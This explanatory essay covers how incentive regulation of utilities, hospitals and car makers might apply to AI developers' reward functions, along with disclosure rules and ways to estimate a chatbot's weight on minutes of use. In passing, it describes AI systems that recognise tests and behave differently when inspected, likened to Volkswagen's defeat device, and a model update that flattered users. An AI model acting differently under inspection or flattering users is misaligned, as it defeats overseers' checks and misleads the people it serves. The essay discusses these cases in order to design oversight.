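China went further and addressed how software sets couriers' targets. In July 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation and six other agencies issued guidance on food delivery. Under the guidance, platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to set these targets. They should instead use a middle value for measures such as the number of orders and the rate of on-time deliveries, and relax delivery times appropriately.

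However, a target based on the middle value of past delivery times can tighten by itself. Suppose the last five deliveries on a route took 24, 27, 30, 34 and 40 minutes, so the target is 30. Couriers who fear a penalty aim to arrive three minutes early in case of a red light, so the slower ones now take 27 minutes. The middle value falls to 27, and everyone aims for 24. After two rounds, the target equals the fastest of the original five times. A platform could prevent this by basing the target on safe riding speeds or by excluding deliveries made under deadline pressure.

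The guidance carried no penalties of its own. China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms added a binding duty to protect the rights of workers whose shifts and orders are assigned by software, but they do not specify how to calculate a delivery time. Meituan, the largest delivery platform, published an explanation of its delivery times in September 2021 and tested time ranges in place of exact deadlines. These were the company's own announcements, and they do not show whether couriers rode more slowly. A platform can also allow five more minutes per order and then assign each courier more orders at once. Couriers notice such a change within a day and can log off or strike over it, so thousands of people can tell a regulator how the software treats them.

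## Incentive regulation of utilities, hospitals and car makers

A regulator can write the reward and leave the method to the firm, instead of capping the reward or keeping certain things out of it. Economists call this incentive regulation. For example, a regulator might charge a companion-chatbot company for every minute that a child spends talking to the chatbot after midnight. The regulator would not need to inspect b, the weight on minutes in training, because the company would have its own reason to lower it. Governments have set the payoffs of utilities and hospitals this way for decades, and they regulate car exhausts similarly, by testing the result.

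### Paying a utility for its costs

An electricity network usually has no competitor, so a regulator controls its prices. Under the traditional American method, cost-of-service regulation, prices cover the company's operating costs plus a permitted return on its capital, such as power lines and substations. A company that recovers whatever it spends has little reason to cut costs. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that the company also gains by owning more capital if the permitted return is higher than investors require.

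Suppose a utility's investors require an 8 per cent annual return on capital and the regulator allows 10 per cent. The utility can meet rising demand by building a $100 million substation or by paying factories $6 million a year to use less power at peak times. Ignoring wear and tear, the substation costs $8 million a year to finance and brings in $10 million, so shareholders gain $2 million a year. Paying the factories costs less but earns shareholders nothing, because the utility only recovers the $6 million it spends.

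Economists long considered the evidence for this effect weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, looked for it in four decades of pricing decisions for American electricity and gas utilities. They estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the permitted return on shareholders' money increases a utility's capital by 3 to 4 per cent. Excessive returns cost customers about $7 billion a year on average, though estimates range from $3 billion to $11 billion depending on how one calculates the return investors require. Most of that cost comes from the high returns themselves, and the extra capital adds fairly little. Utilities also asked for new prices sooner when the existing return was unfavourable and waited longer when it was favourable.

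### The price cap

In 1982 the British government was preparing to privatise British Telecom (BT) and asked the economist Stephen Littlechild how to control its prices. He proposed a cap that ignores the company's costs:

new price ≤ old price × (1 + inflation − X).

Suppose a network charges £100 per customer, inflation is 5 per cent and the regulator has set X at 3 per cent. Next year the network may charge at most £102. If serving a customer costs £95, the network earns £7. If it finds a way to provide the same service for £90, it earns £12, because the cap stays at £102. Under cost-of-service regulation, the £5 saving would go to customers as soon as the regulator reset the price.

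X was largely the result of bargaining. Littlechild (2024) recounts in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* that the Treasury wanted at least 3 per cent for BT and perhaps as much as 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. They took about fifteen months to settle on 3. The government later chose 2 for British Gas and 1 for the main airports. It let the water companies raise prices faster than inflation because they had to pay for cleaner water.

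Prices would drift far from costs if a cap lasted forever, so British regulators reset it about every five years, using what they have learned about the company's costs. This weakens the company's incentive to cut costs towards the end of each period. Suppose the saving of £5 per customer requires a one-off outlay of £12 per customer, and the next review passes the whole saving on to customers.

| Year in which the saving starts | Years the company keeps it | Total saving kept | Gain after the outlay |
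|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | £25 | £13 |
| 2 | 4 | £20 | £8 |
| 3 | 3 | £15 | £3 |
| 4 | 2 | £10 | −£2 |
| 5 | 1 | £5 | −£7 |

From the fourth year, the company does better to wait until after the review to cut costs. Joskow's *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (2014) reports that British utilities appeared to cut costs hardest early in each period.

The company must also believe that the regulator will keep the bargain. When Littlechild was the electricity regulator in the 1990s, newspapers demanded that he tighten the distribution companies' caps before the five years were up, to remove what they saw as excess profits. He refused, but he later proposed caps for the next period, then reopened that review and tightened them. He thought the press wanted him to regulate profits, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. A charge on late-night minutes could create the same problem.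 If one chatbot company found a cheap way to avoid the charge and became very profitable, legislators would be tempted to raise it, and other companies would learn that large profits lead to a higher charge.

Quality can fall under a price cap because the company keeps what it saves by doing worse work. Suppose it saves £4 per customer by trimming fewer trees near its lines, and the average customer then loses power for 20 more minutes a year. If the regulator deducts 10p per customer from revenue for each lost minute, the company loses £2 and still gains £2 overall. At 30p it would lose £6, so it would keep trimming the trees. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, introduced payments and penalties of this kind in 2002, based on the number and length of power cuts. Under such a scheme, the regulator has to estimate what a minute of electricity is worth to customers, and the multitask model still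 predicts that the company will neglect anything the scheme leaves out.

### What the regulator does not know

The company knows better than the regulator how cheaply it could operate. In work published from 1986 onwards, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed what a regulator can do about this. Joskow summarises the possible contracts in one formula, given here with s for the share of any saving that the company keeps:

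revenue = a + (1 − s) × actual cost.

The regulator sets the fixed payment a. The scheme is a price cap if s is 1, and cost-of-service regulation if s is 0 and there is no fixed payment. A high s encourages the company to save, but the regulator has to make the fixed payment large enough to keep even an unlucky company in business, so a lucky one makes a large profit.

Suppose a network costs either £80 or £100 per customer to run, depending on its terrain, and the regulator thinks the two equally likely. In either case the managers could save £10 per customer by working hard, but would do so only if paid at least £4 of it. If they work hard, the easy network therefore needs £74 per customer, including their £4, and the difficult one needs £94.

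| What the regulator offers | Price on an easy network | Price on a difficult network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed price | £94 | £94 | £94 |
| Repayment of actual costs | £80 | £100 | £90 |
| A choice between £75 fixed and repayment | £75 | £100 | £87.50 |
| The ideal, if the regulator knew the terrain | £74 | £94 | £84 |

The choice works because a company with an easy network prefers a profit of £1 to no profit, while one with a difficult network cannot cover its costs with £75. The regulator can therefore tell from a company's choice which kind of network it has. The regulator still pays £3.50 more on average than it would with full information, mostly because nobody works hard on the difficult network. Laffont and Tirole's full solution is a longer menu, with values of s between 0 and 1.

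A chatbot regulator could offer a menu too. A company might choose between a low limit on children's late-night minutes, with no inspection of its training, and a higher limit with inspectors reading its code. Companies that could easily reduce late-night use would presumably choose the low limit, but so would companies that had found a way to falsify the count. Joskow stresses that even price caps depend on the accounting rules and audits that regulators developed for the older system.

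### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation in England a star rating based on about fifty targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of badly rated organisations risked losing their jobs, and well-rated organisations gained more independence. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror". One key target for ambulance services was to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, a service that fell far short on a key target got six penalty points, enough for a rating of zero stars.

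Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments; by the spring of 2004, 5.3 per cent did. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies in time, but by 2003 the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. Waits for planned hospital treatment were longer in the other parts of the UK, which had no star ratings. In March 2003, 10 per cent of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland had been waiting more than a year, compared with almost nobody in England.

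Some of the improvement was false, and some of it harmed other patients. Bevan and Hood collected these examples:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times, and in some records a suspicious number of ambulances arrived just inside 8 minutes.
- Services classed anywhere from under 10 to over 50 per cent of their emergency calls as life-threatening.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours of entry.
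- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Charging a company for each minute that children use its product late at night would invite similar tricks, because the company would keep the records and decide which users counted as children, much as ambulance services decided which calls counted as life-threatening.

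Nobody systematically audited the hospitals' data. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to check, since they wanted good results as much as the managers did. When inspectors surveyed emergency patients in 2004–05, only 77 per cent said they had spent less than four hours there, compared with an official figure of 96 per cent.

Researchers still disagree about whether patients gained overall. *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research which found that hospital activity hardly increased and that hospitals met targets by treating those who had waited longest ahead of more urgent cases. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) argues that the improvements were real. The best evidence for this view concerns the four-hour target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) compared the cluster of patients whose treatment ended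 just before four hours with the pattern expected without a target. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, doctors admitted more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14 per cent. Hospitals can adjust waiting times much more easily than deaths, so this target seems to have saved lives even though staff were timing their decisions to meet it. This is not evidence that the target for new eye patients helped.

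Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make them harder to game. They recommend independent audits of the data, some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure and when, and in-person visits, because staff often tip off inspectors. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* reports that hospitals became better at gaming the target the longer it was in place, so the audits would have to continue.

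### American penalties for readmission

Since October 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The maximum cut was 1 per cent at first and is now 3 per cent. The expected rate depends on how ill a hospital's patients are, so a hospital can improve its result by preventing returns or by recording more illnesses.

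Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that readmissions for the targeted conditions had fallen from 21.5 per cent in 2007 to 17.8 per cent in 2015. Three years later, Ody and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* that much of this decline was illusory. Around the time the penalties began, a new format for insurance claims had let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Even without any cheating, this made patients look sicker and adjusted readmission rates look better. Correcting for the new format removed 48 per cent of the decline. After a further correction for different starting rates, the remaining decline was no larger than the declines at comparison hospitals or for other conditions.

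The penalties may also have discouraged hospitals from readmitting people who needed care. In 2018 Wadhera and colleagues found in Medicare records that deaths after discharge had risen among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Khera and colleagues used similar records and found that the trend in deaths after discharge did not change when Congress passed the penalties or when they took effect. The case for the penalties is therefore weaker than for the four-hour target, under which mortality fell.

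### Cars that detected the test

Limits on car exhausts are an example of performance-based regulation, which sets a result and leaves the method to the company. To check whether a car meets the American limit on nitrogen oxides, a laboratory runs it on rollers at a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test from signals such as speed, steering and air pressure. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

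Outsiders discovered the discrepancy almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from American diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. When California's regulator investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but the regulator still found high emissions when it retested them. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models.

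The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his colleague Jennifer Nash examined the case in *The Law of the Test* (2017). A company subject to a performance standard has to pass the test, and it will save money wherever it can pass without serving the test's purpose. American regulators had already seen this in 1998, when seven makers of diesel truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that kept emissions low in the test but let them rise on the highway. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese adds that enthusiasm for such rules rests mostly on theory, and that little research compares them with other kinds.

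The Volkswagen case also shows why a rule about design is useful. American law forbids "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving, so regulators could build their case on the software as well as the emissions. AI systems can sometimes recognise tests, so a law that charged for late-night minutes could also forbid a chatbot from behaving differently when it detects an inspector.

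### Which requirements a licence can enforce

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose applying incentive regulation to AI developers. They ask when a regulator who sees only a sample of a system's outputs can keep non-compliant systems off the market without driving away compliant ones. In their scheme, a developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn based on how well the system does on the sample. The regulator designs the menu so that developers of non-compliant systems cannot expect to recover the fee, while each compliant developer can find a profitable licence. Because developers know their own systems, those with non-compliant ones should choose not to enter.

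The main theorem is that such a menu exists only for requirements that meet a technical condition and under which any random mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a law allows fewer than 10 conversations in 1,000 in which a chatbot encourages self-harm, and fewer than 10 in which it urges a child to keep secrets from her parents. A company has two chatbots and can send each conversation to one of them at random.

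| System | Self-harm, per 1,000 | Secrecy, per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot G | 16 | 0 | Fails |
| Chatbot H | 0 | 16 | Fails |
| Half G, half H | 8 | 8 | Passes |

The mixture passes even though each conversation is still with a failing chatbot and there are still 16 violations in every 1,000. No menu of licences can handle this correctly, because the mixture's expected earnings under any licence are the average of what G and H would expect to earn. If neither G nor H can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, even though it legally complies.

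A regulator could stop the mixing by requiring the two kinds of violation to total fewer than 10 per 1,000. But that would also exclude an honest chatbot with 6 of each, which the original law allows. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists generally have this problem, even when a regulator could enforce every item separately. A limit on a single average rate avoids it, because two systems that both exceed the limit will still exceed it when mixed. California's vetoed AB 1064 has six separate conditions, so it would be harder to enforce in this way than one overall limit.

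When a requirement is based on an average, the licence can take the form of a bet. Suppose more than 90 per cent of a chatbot's replies must be acceptable. The developer's permitted earnings start at the fee and, up to a maximum, rise by 5 per cent for every acceptable reply in the sample and fall by 45 per cent for every unacceptable one. At exactly 90 per cent, the rises and falls cancel out on average. A developer whose replies are acceptable 95 per cent of the time can expect to gain 2.5 per cent per reply, while one at 80 per cent can expect to lose 5 per cent. The developer can choose the size of the stake and must show that the system complies.

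Singh and colleagues tested a related licence on two image classifiers that distinguished land birds from waterbirds. One relied heavily on the background, and its licence never earned back the fee of 15. The other was trained to do well on birds in unusual settings, and its licence reached the maximum of 250. The experiment involved no real companies, and the theory assumes that developers know how their systems behave and respond rationally to expected profits. The scheme also needs a sample that represents ordinary use, which Volkswagen's software prevented. Since the regulator sees only outputs, the scheme cannot include a ban on b. Singh and colleagues regard rules about a model's internal properties as unenforceable when the regulator cannot observe them, an obstacle that access to the company's code would remove.

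### Private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the results it wanted and license private companies to regulate developers, and each developer would have to hire one of these companies. For a companion chatbot, the government might set a maximum rate of harmful replies. One private regulator might check compliance by reading reward functions and another by sampling conversations. Competition between them should lead to better and cheaper methods.

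Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator, so Clark and Hadfield propose that the government monitor these regulators and withdraw the licences of those that fail to achieve the required results. *Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper by Bova and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to study how the government should pay them. In the model, if regulators are paid only for catching unsafe developers, developers adapt to the amount of checking, which leaves less to catch, and regulators lose the incentive to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

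The government would then need its own way to find harms that a private regulator had missed. If companies had to hand over a random sample of conversations, it could count the harmful replies. A harm such as dependence would be much harder to detect because there is no agreed measure of it, and private regulators would have little reason to look for it if missing it could not cost them their pay.

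## Making developers state what a system optimises for

The least intrusive law on reward functions would only require companies to disclose them. A company that sets b, the weight on minutes of use, to 0.2 when training its companion chatbot could keep that weight if it disclosed it. Regulators, researchers or parents would then decide what to do. How much they learn depends on which questions the law requires the company to answer.

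### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out detailed questions. A Reward Report has six parts. The right-hand column shows what the maker of the companion chatbot might enter.

| Part | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system and when the reward is in force | The date on which b became 0.2 |
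| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures used to reach it, and known reward hacking | Ratings and minutes; a habit of breaking off stories |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects and how they can object | Users and the parents of child users |
| Implementation | How the developer built, scaled and measured the reward | Why 0.2, and when a minute stops counting |
| Evaluation | Tests before release and what they say about real use | Results for users who cannot sleep |
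| System maintenance | When to revise the report, and a log of changes | A revision if use after midnight rises by a tenth |

In the part on intent, developers must also report measures that they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward. Meta's team would therefore have had to report that it used engagement to choose between versions of its AI characters.

In the same part, developers are asked how far ahead the system plans. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of the white paper behind the proposal, explains that a system can shift harms beyond the period its reward covers. For example, a chatbot rewarded only for tonight's rating isn't penalised if the user is tired tomorrow.

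A report written at launch goes out of date because the developer retrains the chatbot on users' reactions and users change their habits, perhaps talking to the chatbot when they would once have rung a friend. Gilbert and colleagues call the change in users' habits exogenous feedback and think designers can never fully foresee it. They therefore want developers to revise the report on a schedule and after certain agreed events. The log of changes might show that the company raised b from 0.05 to 0.2 a month after subscriptions fell. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) would use the same form for systems not trained by reinforcement learning, if their developers keep adjusting them towards some end.

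One of the worked examples is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from the people who talked to it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from Meta's published documents and in correspondence with the designers. Its questions included whether Meta judged the chatbot by the length of its conversations, how often Meta would retrain it, what output would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its operation. A regulator would want to ask all of these. But Meta had chosen to publish a lot about this system, so the example doesn't show how a company would answer if the answers could be used against it.

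*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, 2022) claims that reward reports will allow "more powerful legal standards" and make designers liable for different types of harm. The claim is plausible where the law depends on purpose or foresight. Under Oregon's law on compliments to children, for example, a report that named minutes of use as a goal would supply most of a plaintiff's case. The company's lawyers would therefore advise it to write as little as possible under "known failure modes". A legislature could counter this by treating a complete report as evidence of reasonable care, though a company might then disclose a danger and do nothing about it.

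### Duties in European and Chinese law

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Annex 4* requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation that covers "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of the different parameters, and any trade-offs made in complying with the Act. The provider must write this documentation before selling the system, keep it up to date, and show it to national authorities when they give a reason for asking. The public has no right to see it. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Companion chatbots are generally not high-risk, so their makers would not have to write this documentation even after those dates.

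Under Annex XI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the makers of general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots, must answer almost the same question. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice answer on a standard form. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* says that authorities receive an item only after the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, requests it and states a legal basis and purpose. Signatories keep the form for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

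In Dastra's published copy, the form asks for a "general description" of the main stages of training, including what the model is designed to optimise for. A company could answer that it first trained the model to predict text and then to give replies that people prefer, which is true of nearly every chatbot on the market.

The duty may also miss the company that chose the objective. Suppose the maker of the companion app licenses a general-purpose model and retrains it on minutes of use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* recognises that a company which modifies a model can become its provider. But under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding a term for minutes takes far less, so the app's maker would have no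 file, and the original developer's file would not mention minutes.

The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) has published one for its Apertus 1.5 models. The template for these summaries covers where the data came from, which is useful to someone whose writing may be in it, but has no question about the reward.

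Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance, in plain language. They need not give numbers, so a statement such as "we consider how likely you are to interact with a post" meets much of the requirement. The largest platforms must also explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to regulators on request. The European Commission evidently needed more than the published parameters to investigate X. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and ordered the company to keep records of any changes to the system for the rest of the year.

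China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch, whether or not they are under investigation. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication, and providers must report any changes within ten working days. Rules issued in 2023 extended the filing requirement to generative AI services that can influence or mobilise the public in the same way. Providers must also tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. The items required in the filing do not include the weight an algorithm gives to minutes spent on the service, so whether the regulator learns of it depends on the self-assessment.

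### The weights that X published

X, formerly Twitter, has gone further than these laws require by publishing the numerical weights it uses to rank posts in its feed. A model predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or report a post. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. The score controls the user's feed rather than a chatbot's training, but the weights play the same part as b.

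When Twitter released the code for its recommendation algorithm in March 2023, the algorithm counted a reply as much as 27 retweets and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. The company soon cut the weight for a reply to 13.5, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, called the weights the most important part of the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Twitter had to publish them separately because engineers adjust them too often to keep them in the code. A law requiring companies to publish their source code might therefore not have covered them.

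X released new code in January 2026 but withheld the weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency and could not support an audit (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). In July, according to FOSS Force's *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase* (2026), X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the entire codebase "with no exceptions" and to invite outsiders to confirm that it was the code X runs. The release of 13 August included the weights. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that it left out the systems that use X's language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said that publishing those systems would help spammers.

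These numbers are easy to misread. Social Media Today relayed that copying a post's link is worth about 20 points, 40 times as much as a like. But the weights multiply predictions, and people copy links far less often than they like posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, points out that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. It also found a weight of 0.004 for each second a user is likely to spend on a post. Here is the score of one post, with invented predictions:

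| Signal | Weight | Prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

Viewing time contributes the most points despite having the smallest weight, if the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds. JOPR warns that the model may rescale it. To find out whether X rewards viewing time, a regulator would need the average number of points each signal contributes, which cannot be worked out from the published weights alone. She would also need to know how the scoring affects users. Narayanan gives the example of paying subscribers, whose posts had their scores multiplied by two to four. Their reach may not have grown by the same factor, and only Twitter could have measured it.

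X says outside researchers trained and ran its scoring system before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). But Narayanan notes that the same algorithm generally behaves quite differently when trained on different data, so a copy trained elsewhere may not rank posts as X's does.

The weights have also kept changing. Peter Mick, an X user who uses an AI model to review each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 a few months later. X also published a rule that stops counting predicted replies for posts that solicit them, but Mick could not find the final switch that turns the rule on. His reading is unconfirmed, but if it is right, anyone relying on the August figures would have been wrong by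 the autumn, and even a reader of the latest code could not tell whether that rule was in force.

### Secrets and summaries

Companies often answer demands for disclosure by claiming trade secrecy. The claim has some merit when the information would be published, since a rival who knew which signals keep users talking could save months of experiments. It is much weaker as an objection to filing the information confidentially with authorities, because the AI Act obliges them to protect trade secrets and source code. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice added that giving the customer a complex formula would not count as an explanation.

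X's other reasons for secrecy do not apply equally to chatbots. Publishing a feed's weights may help spammers, but outsiders don't post in a companion chatbot's conversations, so they have less to game. Privacy is a better reason for withholding a trained reward model, which may retain what users wrote. X also published in August what it had withheld on security grounds in January, so a regulator need not accept such claims without checking them.

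A harder problem is that a company may be unable to state briefly and accurately what its system optimises for. A reward model has a great many parameters, and describing it as predicting "which reply people prefer" leaves out which qualities they prefer in a reply. OpenAI could have truthfully disclosed that its GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward, but that would not have shown the company or its readers that the model would flatter people.

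A regulator would learn more from examples. She could give every company the same thousand pairs of replies and ask which reply in each pair its reward function scores higher, and by how much compared with the typical gap. At a b of 0.2, the company in the running example would have to report that the unfinished story scores 12 and the sensible suggestion 10. She would have to keep some pairs secret, since a company could train its reward model to do well on the published ones.

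A single training run may use dozens of rewards: a checking program for mathematics, one reward model for helpfulness, another for safety, and graders for particular kinds of request. If the term for minutes applies to only 2 per cent of training prompts, the company could truthfully call it minor, even if those prompts are all the late-night conversations and the term affects every reply the sleepless user gets. To reveal this, the company would have to break its answer down by type of conversation.

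### Statements that can be false

The usual reply to sceptics is that regulators can punish false or misleading disclosures. Under the AI Act, a company that gives national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent. China can cancel a filing based on false material and, in serious cases, fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a negligible sum for a large platform.

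Twitter provides a precedent. It asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle US government charges that it had deceived users and broken an earlier order. The government could act because Twitter had told users that the details were for security, although using them for advertising was not in itself the offence.

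Requiring developers to state what a system optimises for works only if the statement is specific enough to be proved false. A developer could defend "We train our companion to be supportive and engaging" after almost any discovery about how the companion was trained. A regulator could disprove a more specific claim, such as "No reward depends on how long users talk, and we did not use conversation length to choose between versions", if it were false. If the law punishes false statements but accepts vague ones, careful lawyers will recommend vague ones, so the regulator has to write the questions. It could ask for every input to the reward, the unit, weight and average contribution of each, the measures used to choose the released version, and the date of each change.

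Someone still has to be able to detect false answers, some of which will be honest mistakes by a legal department that never spoke to the engineers. The EU's wording covers these mistakes because it penalises "incorrect" information as well as misleading information. A company that wants to avoid the fine therefore has to find out what its teams reward. At a firm with dozens of graders and several training groups, the people who sign the form may not already know.

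## Checking whether a system keeps the rule

A law against rewarding minutes of use does little unless someone outside the company can find out b, the weight on minutes. A regulator can read the company's training code, test the finished chatbot, analyse its records, or make the company prove how it trained the chatbot. These methods need different kinds of access and fail in different ways.

### Reading the code and the records

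If a company computes its reward as rating + b × minutes, an inspector with the training code and its settings can read the value of b. She also needs the records of the training run, because the company could otherwise show her one file and train with another. The records show what reward the company used at each stage, which conversations it trained on and how it chose the version it released.

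*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), a paper on pricing software, gives several reasons to doubt code inspection. It takes costly work by experts, it may expose trade secrets, and reading the code of a deep neural network reveals little about how the network behaves. A learned reward model has the same problem. Its code may only load several billion numbers and return a score. The model's only input is the text of a conversation, so an inspector will find no input called "minutes", even if the model gives high scores to unfinished stories because the annotators liked them.

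She therefore has to experiment on the reward model. Suppose she collects replies that independent raters scored at 7 and uses the company's logs to find how long users stayed after each one. If the reward model gives an average of 7 to replies followed by 10 minutes of use and 9 to replies followed by 30, it in effect adds 0.1 points for each extra minute. The test could wrongly find a violation if the raters overlooked a quality, such as humour, that deserves points and also keeps people talking. It could miss a violation if the reward model favours unfinished stories only late at night and her sample contains no late conversations.

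### Estimating b from the chatbot's choices

A regulator who can only talk to the chatbot can estimate b by finding out how much quality it gives up for longer use. She needs prompts to which the chatbot gives one of two replies, where one reply leads to 20 more minutes of use but has a lower rating. She then varies the gap between the ratings and counts how often the chatbot gives the longer-lasting reply. With the same assumptions as before about the starting point and the penalty for drift, she would find these shares:

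| Rating points given up for 20 more minutes | Share if b = 0 | Share if b = 0.1 | Share if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 6 | 5% | 12% | 27% |

If the chatbot gives each of the two replies half the time when the gap is 2 points, then 20 minutes are worth 2 points, so b is 0.1. Under these assumptions, 400 replies at that gap would be enough to estimate b to within about 0.02.

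The estimate depends on which replies the language model favoured before reinforcement learning. Suppose it already favoured the longer-lasting ones by two to one, perhaps because its training data included a lot of serial fiction. With b at zero, the chatbot would then be indifferent at a gap of about 1.4 points, and the regulator would infer a b of 0.07 for a company that had never rewarded minutes. She could correct this error by testing the model from before reinforcement learning, but only the company has it.

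She also has to know how the company's reward model would rate each reply and how long users would stay, which again requires the company's data or an experiment on users. The estimate is valid only if the chatbot learned what the reward scored, unlike the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. Some reward terms also have no detectable effect on behaviour.

Even a good estimate applies only to the situations tested. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. Software may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's did.

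### A statistical test for pricing software

Researchers have developed a more formal test for software that sets prices. In simulations, reinforcement-learning programs rewarded only for their own profit have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Inspecting the reward would not help, because no legislature would forbid a seller to pursue profit. American antitrust law generally requires evidence of an agreement, and these programs leave none.

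The test by Hartline and colleagues assumes that a competing seller charges whatever earns her the most, given her rivals' prices, while a colluding seller charges more. The regulator measures the difference by calculating calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, this is how much more she would have earned, on average, by charging some other price on those same occasions.

In the paper's example, expressed here in pence, two sellers offer rival products. Customers value each product at anything from 0 to 100p, with every value equally likely. Seller 1's cost is 10p and Seller 2's is 20p. They charge about 50p and 55p if they compete, and about 60p and 66p if they collude. At 60p, Seller 1 sells to 34 per cent of customers and earns an average of 17.1p per potential customer. If she had charged 52p while Seller 2 stayed at 66p, she would have sold to 42 per cent and earned 17.7p.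 Her calibrated regret is therefore about 0.6p.

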